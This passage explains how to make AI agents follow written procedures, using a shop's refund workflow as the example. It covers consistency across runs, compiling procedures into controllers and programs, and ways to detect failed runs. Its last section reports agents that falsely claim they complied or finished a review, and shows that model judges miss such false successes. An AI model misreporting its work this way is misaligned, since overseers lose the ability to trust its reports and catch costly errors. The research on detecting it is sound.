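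The shop would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the agent handles a case correctly at least 90% of the time. To show a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, it would need 299. Few shops will run that many tests for every kind of refund, so a shop should save most of its repeated runs for cases where a mistake is expensive, such as flagged orders and refunds just over $500.

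### Are newer models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the corrected airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored the consistency of each task's outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed.

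Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but consistency of outcome remained low, and even the newest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Their dashboard for *τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows how loosely accuracy and consistency are connected. In March 2026, two agents with accuracies of 83.1% and 78.5% had consistency scores of 0.77 and 0.50. An agent with an accuracy of only 32.1% scored 0.69, because failing every time also counts as consistent. (The researchers corrected a mistake in this measure after an early draft of their paper, so the exact values may have changed.)

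*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports more favourable results. Agents diagnosed the cause of each software failure three times with each of two GPT-5.6 models. The share of cases that an agent solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the stronger model, Sol, than with the weaker one, Luna. But the share that it solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the stronger model mainly improved consistency. With Luna, one agent's accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% between runs, enough to reverse a comparison based on a single run.

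The banking scores also suggest progress in consistency. GPT-5.2's pass^4 was 36% of its pass^1, and GPT-5.5's was 55%. Higher accuracy alone would produce part of that increase, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

Results on difficult tasks still vary widely between runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs, but only 7 in all three. Of 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 in all three. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test of circuit design, ran leading models twice on each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 28% to 39% of the tasks, depending on how much guidance it had, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33%.

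Newer models are therefore more consistent on some tasks, but the gains are uneven and often smaller than the gains in accuracy. A refund procedure has few tools and clear rules, so it is probably one of the tasks on which models have improved more, but the shop would still need to run it repeatedly to find out.

A repeated-run test should compare the arguments of the agent's tool calls as well as the steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how similar an agent's tool calls were when it received the same request repeatedly. Average similarity was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the arguments. Some differences in arguments are harmless, such as two wordings of the same message to a customer, but a difference in the amount of a refund is not. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were less consistent in the order of their actions than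 in the kinds of action they chose, which matters if the fraud check has to come before the payment.

### Changing the model

The results of the prose referral workflow also depended more on the model than those of the compiled version. Across the six models that Xu and colleagues tried, the success rate ranged from 28% to 60% with the prose version and from 72% to 88% with the compiled one. The six models either all passed or all failed on 12 of 25 cases (48%) with the prose version and on 20 of 25 (80%) with the compiled one.

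The weakest model passed only seven cases with the prose version, so of the 12 cases on which all six models agreed, at most seven were passes and at least five were failures. Some of the disagreement on the other 13 cases may have little to do with differences between the models, because an unstable case can also produce different results in two runs of the same model.

Changing the model had an even larger effect on some other procedures. The table shows success rates with the original prose:

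| Procedure | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order fulfilment | 86% | 0% | 90% |
| Patient intake | 85% | 9% | 94% |
| Video annotation | 72% | 50% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B failed all 29 order fulfilment cases. This looks more like one systematic fault, such as output in the wrong format, than 29 separate mistakes. A short trial would have exposed it. The compiled versions of these three procedures scored at least 90% with every model. None of the models tested was a flagship in 2026, and the strongest models may well differ less from each other.

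Changing models can also change which parts of a workflow are carried out consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found that GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead than on those where it should stop. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. A shop that switched models could therefore get better at completing refunds and worse at holding them for approval, even if its average stayed the same.

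The shop should treat a new model as it would a new procedure, by rerunning its test cases and comparing the results case by case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired statistical tests for this purpose, because pass^k is an aggregate and can hide changes in individual tasks. Suppose the old model passes 40 of 50 cases, and the new one fixes eight of the failures but fails five cases the old one passed. The pass rate rises six points, to 43 of 50, but staff won't know to check the five new failures. A split of eight to five could easily arise by chance, so the shop would have little evidence that the new model is better.

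If the provider allows it, the shop should also fix the exact model version. Otherwise the model may change without anyone rerunning the tests.

### Changing the wording

Rabanser and colleagues also tested how much the wording of a request matters. GPT-4o rewrote each request five ways, keeping the meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a small set of tools limits the harm of a misreading, whereas an agent searching the web can take entirely different steps. This is fairly reassuring for a refund agent, whose customers will all phrase their requests differently.

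The wording of the procedure itself may need more care. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the SkillCreator rewrite of the video annotation procedure roughly halved GLM-4.7-Flash's success rate but raised Qwen3-235B's from 32% to 86%. Qwen3-235B had done worse than GLM-4.7-Flash with the original text, but did much better than it with the rewrite. Unlike the reworded requests, the rewritten procedure may not have kept exactly the same meaning, so these differences don't measure the effect of style alone.

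People who maintain a procedure usually revise it after seeing an agent make mistakes, so over time the text may come to suit that agent's model. When they switch models, they should test the new one with the existing text before revising it. If they change both at once, they won't know which change caused a new failure.

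## Moving control from the model into code

However carefully a shop words its procedure, the model still decides at every call what to do next. Code can take over some of these decisions. The table lists the main ways of doing this, starting with those that leave the most to the model:

| Approach | What code does during the run | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Better prose | Nothing | Everything |
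| Structured prose | Nothing | Everything |
| Guards on tool calls | Blocks calls that break a rule | Which permitted call to make, and when to stop |
| A controller | Keeps the position and determines when the agent may advance | How to carry out the current step |
| Full translation into a program | Runs the steps and tests the conditions | Only the parts that need interpretation |

An agent has fewer ways to go wrong as more of the control moves into code. But somebody has to translate the procedure first, and a mistake in the translation affects every run.

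### Rewriting, structuring and guarding

Rewriting a procedure's text takes the least effort, but its effect is hard to predict. When Xu and colleagues had SkillCreator rewrite 11 procedures, Qwen3-235B's average score rose from 60% to 76% and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 62% to 66%, but GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 46%.

Dantanarayana and colleagues tried a more systematic method, GEPA, in which a model repeatedly revises the instructions using feedback on earlier runs. After 45 trials on 11 compliance skills, GPT-4o met only 37.2% of the skills' requirements, up from 32.6%, even though GEPA was optimising that score.

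Adding structure to the prose also has mixed effects. Yu and colleagues (July 2026) put SOPBench's bank procedures into a code-like layout without changing the wording of any rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate rose from 70.4% to 84.8%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 65.6% to 52.8%. The layout had Chinese labels, which may explain part of the fall. With English labels, Qwen's pass rate fell by 5.6 points, which could be due to chance.

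Amazon's Agent SOP format did no better on average than the original prose instructions on the 120 cases that Wang and colleagues used to test their controller, COVENANT. Across five models, agents passed an average of 43.0% of cases with Agent SOPs and 43.2% with the original instructions. Agent SOPs scored about 19 points lower than the originals with Kimi-K2.7-Code and about 11 points higher with MiniMax-M2.7. Wang and colleagues didn't match the conditions, so they offer these figures only as context, and the figures are weak evidence about the format.

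A guard has a more certain effect, because it checks each tool call and blocks any that break a rule. For example, a guard could refuse every refund payment until the fraud check has returned a result. But as Dantanarayana and colleagues point out, blocking forbidden actions doesn't ensure that required ones happen. The refund agent can still end its turn without logging the case, because it never makes a call for the guard to block. The shop could add a check at the end of the run, but that code would have to know which steps this order required, so the shop would have built much of a controller.

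### Showing the model one step at a time

*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an early controller built around GPT-4. A person writes the procedure as a graph of actions and conditions, and code tracks the agent's position in it. At each point, the agent can use only the tools needed for the next steps.

On 134 household tasks in a text-based game, the agent succeeded in 88.8%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary agent given the same worked examples. The difference is about six tasks, so it could be chance. The agent with restricted tools also broke the procedure using tools it was allowed. One kind of task required it to pick up an object and examine it under a desk lamp, but it tended to pick up the lamp. Restricting the tools doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses the same tool to pick up both.

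The system in Yu and colleagues' *Compile, Then Page* also uses code to track the position in the workflow. A compiler turns SOPBench's rules into a program with one function for each kind of request and a subroutine for each check. The software shows the model only the function or subroutine it is working on, about 570 characters instead of 10,000. When a subroutine finishes, the model reports its result with evidence from a tool, and the software brings back the function that called it. The software never blocks an action, even if the model has skipped a check, but the record shows the omission.

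Yu and colleagues compared three ways of giving models the procedure on SOPBench's 125 bank cases (July 2026):

| Model | Official prose | Whole program in the prompt | Active part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

When shown only the active part of the program, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly refused all 86 requests it should have refused. But Qwen2.5-7B completed only 10.3% of the valid requests, down from 46.2% with the whole program. The effect also varied by model across SOPBench's other domains. Showing only the active part fixed 75 cases and broke 31 for Qwen3.7-Plus, but fixed 59 and broke 237 for Qwen2.5-7B.

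Putting the active part of the program first helped more than hiding the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 88.2% of 819 cases with the ordinary program, 91.0% with the active part placed above the whole program, and 92.9% with the active part alone.

On the bank cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 169,000 prompt tokens per case on average with this method, compared with 86,000 for the whole program, because it made many more calls to report its progress. The compiler starts from machine-readable rules, so this study doesn't show how well a system can translate prose.

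### How COVENANT controls a run

COVENANT does start from prose. Its compiler borrows the stages that an ordinary compiler uses for a programming language:

1. Code splits the document at headings, numbered steps and paragraph breaks, and a language model labels the role of each piece.
2. The model extracts the actions and conditions from each piece.
3. Code assembles them into a syntax tree, which shows how steps and branches fit inside one another.
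4. Code converts the tree into a control-flow graph. Each action becomes a node, and each condition becomes a decision node with one exit for true and one for false.

In the refund procedure, the approval rule would become a decision node. Its "true" exit leads to the manager's approval, its "false" exit skips it, and both rejoin before the payment.

Wang and colleagues prove that the last stage preserves every path in the tree and adds none. The proof doesn't cover the language model's reading of the text. If the model reads "or" as "and" in the approval rule, the graph will contain the same mistake.

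The controller repeats a cycle that the paper calls verify, repair and commit. It gives the agent only the current node's task, with the relevant history and instructions, and the agent returns a result with supporting evidence. Code checks the form of the result, and further checks, some of them by a language model, test its content. The content checks require, for example, that a value come from the instructions or a tool result, and that a condition hold before the agent acts on it.

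If the result passes, the controller records it and moves to the next node. If it fails, the controller discards the result, stays at the current node and sends the agent the reason for the failure. When the agent has no attempts left, the run stops.

This protects the controller's records, but the shop can still lose money if the payment tool runs before the check, because rejecting the result doesn't reverse the payment. The shop therefore needs an interface that holds the payment call until the controller approves it.

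### COVENANT's results

The 3,000 runs in which Wang and colleagues counted failures had no controller. The researchers repeated each run with COVENANT in control (July 2026), and the overall success rate rose from 43.2% to 73.1%. It rose for all 25 combinations of agent and model, by between 10 and 38 percentage points.

According to GLM-5.1's labels, trace misalignment fell from 12.9% to 5.6% of runs, and execution misalignment fell from 38.1% to 17.0%. But COVENANT failed in 184 (14%) of the 1,296 pairs in which the agent had succeeded by itself.

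Success rose by 38 points on the retail tasks, which most resemble the refund agent's work, but fell by 4 points on the airline tasks. With COVENANT, the agent passed 57 airline cases that it had failed alone, but failed 73 that it had passed. Five tasks account for 62 of those 73 failures. One of them requires the agent to cancel every reservation that meets certain conditions, and with COVENANT the agent often cancelled just one. The syntax tree has sequences and branches but no loops, so it cannot directly represent "repeat this for each reservation". A shop would have the same problem with a customer who wants refunds on several orders.

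Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately on 85 cases, using Claude Code with GLM-5.1:

| Version | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 34 (40.0%) |
| Code offers only actions whose preconditions hold | 36 (42.4%) |
| Controller follows the graph | 60 (70.6%) |
| Controller also checks each result | 63 (74.1%) |

The second version, which gained only two cases, works much like a guard because the agent still chooses among the permitted actions. Most of the improvement came from no longer relying on the model to track its place in the workflow. Checking each result added three cases here but slightly lowered the score on the full set of 120. The four versions came from two stages of the software's development, so other changes to the software may explain some of the differences.

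The second version takes its rules from FlowAgent, a 2025 controller that requires procedures to be written in its own description language. FlowAgent averaged 26.0% on the 120 cases, well below agents with no controller. This comparison is also unmatched, but it suggests that adding a controller doesn't always help.

COVENANT made 1.26 times as many model calls as the agent alone and took 2.48 times as long, raising the average time per case from about 2.4 minutes to 6. A customer may notice that delay in a chat, but it hardly matters for refunds that run overnight.

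Several features of the test make the gain hard to attribute to the controller alone:

- **Adapters.** COVENANT used software written for each benchmark, which could convert arguments into the required form and repair some proposed calls. This may explain part of the 47-point gain on tasks that test exactly that conversion.
- **Computing effort.** The agents without COVENANT had no verifier and no guided retries. A simple second attempt might have helped them too.
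- **Execution.** In 15 of the 120 cases, the model received the whole graph in a single call, so these cases didn't test step-by-step control.
- **Translation.** Wang and colleagues made the graphs during development and didn't independently check whether they preserved every instruction. Their automatic audit accepted all 120 graphs and rejected 600 deliberately damaged ones, but it tests only whether a graph is well formed.

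### How ARTIC compiles a procedure

ARTIC, the compiler from Xu and colleagues, produces a Python program that runs the steps in order and gives each one to a separate agent. In a simplified notation, with the artifacts that each step reads and writes, the refund procedure might become:

```
look_up_order    reads: request            writes: order
check_flag       reads: order              writes: flag
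if order.amount > 500 or flag:
    ask_manager  reads: order, flag        writes: approval
    if approval is a refusal: stop
pay_refund       reads: order              writes: receipt
notify_customer  reads: order, receipt     writes: message
log_case         reads: order, approval, receipt
```

The payment step receives the order record but not the customer's message, so the agent paying the refund can't copy a wrong amount from the message. Code also evaluates the `if` line, so no agent has to apply the rule that either condition is enough.

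A language model writes the first draft of such a workflow. Code then estimates how hard each step would be for an agent, using four measures:

- **Control-flow complexity** counts the independent routes through a step, using a standard measure of program complexity. For a simple program, it is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A single agent handling the whole refund would have to consider the amount, the flag and the manager's answer, for a score of 4.
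- **Context pressure** estimates how much text a step accumulates. Consecutive actions add up, a branch counts only its longest route, and a loop multiplies its contents by the number of repetitions. If one refund produces 1,400 tokens, a step that handles 20 refunds scores 28,000.
- **Compaction pressure** is the size of the results that would have to survive a summary of the history.
- **Artifact cost** is the total size of the stored results. It discourages the compiler from splitting the work into more steps than necessary.

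The model revises the draft in response, usually by splitting a difficult step. In the patient-referral workflow, for example, one step calculated the risk score and checked eligibility for two programmes. The compiler divided it into three steps, and the agent that checks eligibility for complex care no longer receives the doctor's request for chronic care.

Next, ARTIC checks the draft against the original text. Ordinary code looks for missing results. It would find one in the refund example, because `log_case` reads an approval, but a $40 order without a flag never gets one. The compiler would have to record "not required" on that route or change what `log_case` reads. A language model then compares the draft with the original one section at a time, since a small section is easier to judge than a whole procedure.

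The last check is a dry run. The compiler lists the conditions in the procedure and generates cases in which changing one condition should change the outcome. For the approval rule, these would include a flagged $40 order and an unflagged $620 order, the two cases that show whether the compiled version confuses "or" with "and". A language model works through each case twice, once with the original text and once with the compiled version, and the compiler compares the results.

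A dry run of the referral workflow caught a step that checked whether a referral existed but not whether the sender had the right to make one. However, neither simulation is compared with a known correct answer, so the dry run won't reveal a mistake if the model misreads the text the same way both times.

### ARTIC's results

Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 procedures, ten from SOP-Bench and the patient referral. They graded the final output, and the table gives averages across the procedures (2026):

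| Model carrying out the work | Original prose | Rewritten prose | Generated code | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 66% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 76% | 72% | 85% |

A coding agent produced the generated code by writing a Python program directly from the text. The average gain from prose to ARTIC was 28 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 36 points. Its gain is still large, at about 25 points, without order fulfilment and patient intake, the two procedures it almost always failed with prose.

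Individual procedures differ much more than the averages do. These are some of Qwen3-235B's scores:

| Procedure | Original prose | Rewritten prose | Generated code | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient referral | 40% | 56% | 8% | 76% |
| Customer service | 64% | 90% | 48% | 92% |
| Order fulfilment | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Warehouse inspection | 80% | 82% | 50% | 50% |

Xu and colleagues found that the generated programs often relied on simple rules such as matching keywords. These rules worked for straightforward procedures but failed almost completely on patient referrals, which shows the danger of careless translation into code. In customer service, however, a rewrite achieved nearly as much as full compilation.

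Warehouse inspection is the clearest case against compiling. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores there to decisions that need judgement. But Qwen3-235B got 80% right from the original text, so a capable model could make most of those decisions. Both code versions scored exactly 50% with all three models, probably because the translations hard-coded some wrong decisions, which a better model could not correct.

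A further test with GLM-4.7-Flash on the 25 referral cases shows which parts of the compiler matter:

| Version of the compiler | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88% |
| Without dry runs | 80% |
| Without dry runs or other validation | 72% |
| With validation, but without dry runs or burden measures | 48% |
| Without any of these | 0% |

The original prose also scored 48%, so turning the text into validated steps didn't improve the score until the compiler also split the difficult steps. Each case is worth four points, so the differences between the top three rows could be due to chance.

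Compiling a workflow with GLM-5 typically took under five minutes and cost less than $3 on average, not counting later repairs. For the referral workflow, compiling cost $38.19 with GPT-5.4, $13.27 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $2.02 with GLM-5. The resulting workflows scored 76%, 84% and 80% respectively, so the best and worst differed by only two cases. Xu and colleagues don't report the total cost of running the compiled workflows, which use more agents that each read less text.

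### SIGIL: which steps need a model at all

SIGIL, from Dantanarayana and colleagues, also translates a skill into a program. It first lists the skill's requirements, with links to the source text, then expresses them using a set of 13 instructions. Some call a model, for example to choose among options or write a message. Others run a tool, test a condition or repeat a section. The `DELEGATE` instruction hands an open-ended task to an agent. Fixed rules then turn these instructions into a program without further interpretation by a model.

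For a refund, code could look up the order and the flag, apply the approval rule, pay the customer and log the case. The model would only need to understand the customer's request and write the notification. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) proposes a similar division between "derive", for exact computation, and "infer", for a model's judgement. It includes no experiments, but it points out that a model's judgement can still determine which branch the code takes, so the system should record that judgement.

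Dantanarayana and colleagues (September 2026) tested three tasks for each of the 11 compliance skills, running each task three times. Agents working from the original skill files met an average of 26.2% to 54.0% of the requirements, depending on which of the four models they used. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models scored 100%. Programs compiled by two other models scored between 96.4% and 100%.

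The improvement is plausible, since a program that always runs a check can't skip it, but the perfect score deserves some doubt. Only 83.7% of the mandatory requirements were built into the structure of Opus's programs, and the rest remained instructions to the model. To earn that score, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, would have had to follow every one of these instructions and make every required judgement correctly in all 99 runs. GPT-5 graded the runs using both the program and the trace, so it may have given too much credit for rules it could see in the code.

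The results on SkillsBench are more convincing because the benchmark has its own automatic checks. An agent chose and combined skills to solve 87 tasks, using either the original files or the compiled programs. The compiled programs raised the average share of checks passed by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2.

On the compliance skills, SIGIL also used 21% to 45% fewer tokens than the original files with three of the models, not counting compilation. This is because SIGIL coordinates the steps in code, whereas COVENANT and Yu and colleagues' system need extra model calls to coordinate them. Llama-3.1-8B used about twice as many tokens with SIGIL, but only because it had stopped before finishing the work when using the original files.

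### Do stronger models need this less?

Most of the models that ran the workflows in these studies were cheap or had openly available weights, while the compilers often used stronger models. In ARTIC's case, this leaves open whether giving the original prose to the stronger model would bring the same benefit.

Claude Opus 5 provides the best evidence that compiled programs can help a model even when a better model didn't write them. It gained 20.8 points on SkillsBench when it ran programs it had compiled itself. On the compliance skills, it met at most 54.0% of the requirements when it worked from prose. But GLM-5.2 gained only 3.5 points on SkillsBench, so the size of the gain doesn't depend simply on a model's general ability.

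COVENANT's results also show no sign that the controller helps stronger models less. GLM-5.2, which had the highest average without the controller (47.3%), gained 34 points with it. MiniMax-M2.7, which had the lowest (36.3%), gained 28. However, their averages without the controller were only 11 points apart, and neither was close to the maximum score.

The gain must shrink once a model follows the prose nearly perfectly. Yu and colleagues' results already show this for rewriting, since Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% of bank cases whether its prompt contained the official text or the compiled program. How soon this happens elsewhere probably depends on the procedure. Leading models now pass more than 80% of the standard retail tasks in τ-bench, so a controller has limited room to improve on them. The best models still fail nearly half their runs on the long company handbooks of HANDBOOK.md, but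 nobody has tested these compilers there.

A compiled workflow may also benefit less from a better model. ARTIC's scores were identical for all three models on five of the 11 procedures. That consistency is useful when switching to a cheaper model, but a more capable model may not fix the remaining errors. Anyone who compiles a procedure should therefore keep testing the prose version with new models. If the prose version starts to score higher, as it did in warehouse inspection, the fault is probably in the translation into code.

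### What the shop gives up

A compiled refund workflow has no route for a customer who wants half the money back and a replacement part, so it has to stop or pass the case to a person. These studies mostly test cases that the written procedure covers, so they don't show how often a compiled workflow would fail on a request that a sensible agent could handle.

Translation can also remove choices that the text allows. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a sound translation may omit a permitted route as long as it doesn't add a forbidden one. If the text lets the agent notify the customer and log the case in either order, requiring the notification first would usually do no harm. But if the procedure accepts either a receipt or a bank statement as proof of purchase, and the compiler keeps only the receipt, the workflow will reject valid claims while appearing to follow the rules.

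Yu and colleagues chose not to block actions partly for this reason. Customers change their minds and supply evidence in different orders during a conversation, so a controller that enforces one order may stop a legitimate request. They rely instead on the model to stay on course, but still recommend hard guards in the tools for irreversible actions. The refund agent could divide control the same way. The model would decide what to ask the customer and when, but the payment tool would not run without the fraud check and any required approval.

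Ye and colleagues argue that companies revise their procedures too often for hand-written programs to be practical outside a few common tasks. Automatic compilation removes much of the programming work, but somebody has to check the new code after each revision. The person who knows the procedure best may not be able to read Python, so the shop should have her review example orders and their expected decisions instead. She can tell whether a flagged $40 order should go to a manager without reading the code.

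## Detecting failed runs and weighing their cost

Testing an agent before release shows a shop how the agent usually behaves, but not which of today's refunds went wrong. The easiest evidence to check is the message the agent writes at the end of each run, such as "I've processed this refund according to the procedure". But the same model that made any mistakes also writes this message, and the basic agent loop doesn't compare it with the tool calls.

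### What the agent claims

The pharmacy task in HANDBOOK.md shows how wrong such a message can be. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the insurer a request based on a lab result that was one day past the six-month limit. It never opened the lab file, though the date was in the filename, `igglevel_09292025.pdf`. The handbook required the agent to put such a request on hold, but it logged no hold and alerted nobody. It then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

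Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently claiming that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. They don't give an exact count. Successful runs presumably end the same way, and if so, the claim can't be used to tell good runs from bad ones.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false claims directly. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files all fitted in the models' context windows. A file counted as opened if the model saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%):

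| What the agent reported in the 774 incomplete runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 (52.8%) |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 (27.5%) |
| Admitted the gap | 152 (19.6%) |

Agents opened every file in only 366 runs, so even if they claimed a full review in all of those runs, more than half of all such claims were false. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to use sub-agents made complete reviews more common, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents usually hid this in their reports.

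These rates don't apply to all work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the false claims did hide real omissions. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. (Some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks.)

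Customer service is closer to the shop's work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench. Just under half of the failed airline and retail runs ended with a message that claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that the database didn't contain. These were about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, so written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false claims of success.

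Advani identified these cases mainly from the wording of the last message, so the count may include agents that did what they claimed but got another part of the task wrong. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the fix had worked, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, but a customer who can verify the result, for example by looking up a refund, is a useful check on the agent.

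False reports are also common in everyday use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 times when a developer objected to something the agent had done. 23% of these objections involved the agent misreporting its own work.

### Ways to find a bad run

**Comparing final records.** A live shop doesn't have a stored correct answer for each case, as a benchmark does, but it can check its records against each other. Every payment should match an order and have a log entry, and every payment above $500 should have an approval. These checks are easy to run and catch many omissions. *CompanyBench* (Ma, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on a financial firm's historical tasks often treated the numerical answer as the end of the job. Even when their analysis was correct, they skipped the chat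 message or ticket that the task also required, and a program can easily detect a missing ticket.

An agent can leave the correct records without following the procedure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in runs that had passed τ-bench's own test, and found at least one in about 27% of GPT-5's successful runs and in more than three-quarters of Mistral-Large-3's. In the airline cases they examined by hand, only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were breaches of policy in what the agent did. Most of the others were false statements to the customer about policies or data.

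**Requiring evidence for each step.** The agent's report becomes more useful if code can check it. For the fraud check, the agent might have to write:

```
step: fraud check
order: A-1042
evidence: tool result 7
```

Code then opens result 7 and confirms that it is a fraud check on that order. In the pharmacy case, the agent would have had to cite a tool result with the contents of the lab report, and there wasn't one.

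Such evidence proves that a result reached the model, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the right profiles in the finance task and still accepted an analyst's approval of his own expense. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the agents that opened every file missed a third of the planted defects.

**Checking the trace automatically.** The shop can also run rules over the trace, the full record of tool calls, as some benchmarks do. One rule could flag any payment without an earlier fraud check on the same order, and another any call the procedure doesn't mention. Unlike evidence the agent selects, the trace includes actions the agent never reported. But code can't easily decide whether a refund was "suspicious" or whether a message promised the customer too much.

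A second model can read a whole run and assess things that code can't, but Advani found that these judges were poor at spotting false success. The study tested five judges, all from 2025 or earlier, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task description didn't help, apparently because they treated confident wording as a sign of completion.

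A simple classifier based on word counts reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before. When each method flagged a tenth of the runs in its test, the published figures imply these rates:

| | False successes flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 72% | about 5% |
| Best model judge | 13% | about 8% |

Advani also presents the 72% and 13% as what each method would find with the same amount of human review. That comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would have found only about a fifth of the false successes. The classifier still does much better once we account for the good runs each method flagged.

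But the classifier isn't ready for general use. Half its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. To use it, a company would need perhaps 50 to 100 labelled examples of false successes from its own work, and as many of real ones.

Model judges may do better with narrower questions. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and asked it to identify the turn in which each violation occurred. They checked 131 of the runs it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They didn't measure how many violations it missed, so this doesn't contradict Advani's result. A shop has no expected solution for a live case, but it can still ask a judge "did the agent promise anything outside the refund policy?" instead of "did the agent succeed?"

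**Reading a sample.** A person with the procedure and the full trace can recognise every kind of failure, but can't read many runs. If 4% of runs contain a failure and staff read 50 of 1,000, they will find two on average and have a 13% chance of finding none. Sampling therefore catches few individual failures, but it is a good way to estimate how much the other checks miss, provided the sample includes runs that no check has flagged.

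The table applies the five methods to the refund agent. "Sometimes" means a model can recognise the failure but may well overlook it. The last column applies only to runs that somebody reads.

| Failure | Final records | Evidence for each step | Automatic trace check | Second model | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Only if the step leaves a record | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
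| Wrong branch | If stored data decide the branch | If the agent must cite the facts behind its choice | If stored data decide the branch | Sometimes, including matters of judgement | Yes |
| Invented argument | If another record has the right value | If the agent must cite the value's source | If the value should match an earlier result | Sometimes | Yes |
| Missing approval | If the shop records approvals | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
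| Out-of-scope action | Only in records that the shop compares | No | Yes, except for a permitted call on the wrong target | Sometimes | Yes |
| Lost rule | Only if breaking the rule changes a record | Only if the rule belongs to a step | Only if somebody has written the rule as code | Sometimes, if the judge has the rule | Yes |

Trace checks detect the most failures in a procedure like this one, and once written, they cost almost nothing per run. A lost rule is the hardest failure to detect, because the agent may behave correctly for a long time before the rule matters.

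### What undetected failures cost

A simple formula helps to decide how much checking is worthwhile:

expected loss = runs × failure rate × share undetected × loss per failure

Take a shop with the following invented figures. Its agent handles 1,000 refunds and pays 4% of them without a required approval, which makes 40 bad payments. The shop's checks catch 75% of these, so 10 go undetected, and each of those costs $300 on average:

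1,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × $300 = $3,000

Each term is easy to get wrong. The failure rate is a share of all refunds, not just of those that need approval. If only 100 of the 1,000 refunds needed a manager's approval, 40 missing approvals would be a 4% failure rate, but the agent would have skipped 40% of the required approvals. A payment counts as caught only if the shop can still stop it or recover the money. The $300 average must include refunds the manager would have approved anyway, on which the shop lost nothing.

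When an agent falsely reports that it followed the workflow, a larger share of failed runs goes undetected. If staff close every case the agent reports as complete without checking further, the shop could miss all 40 bad payments and lose $12,000.

Checking flagged refunds also costs money. If half of all flags are false alarms, staff have to review 60 refunds to catch 30 bad ones. At a hypothetical $5 per review, that adds $300.

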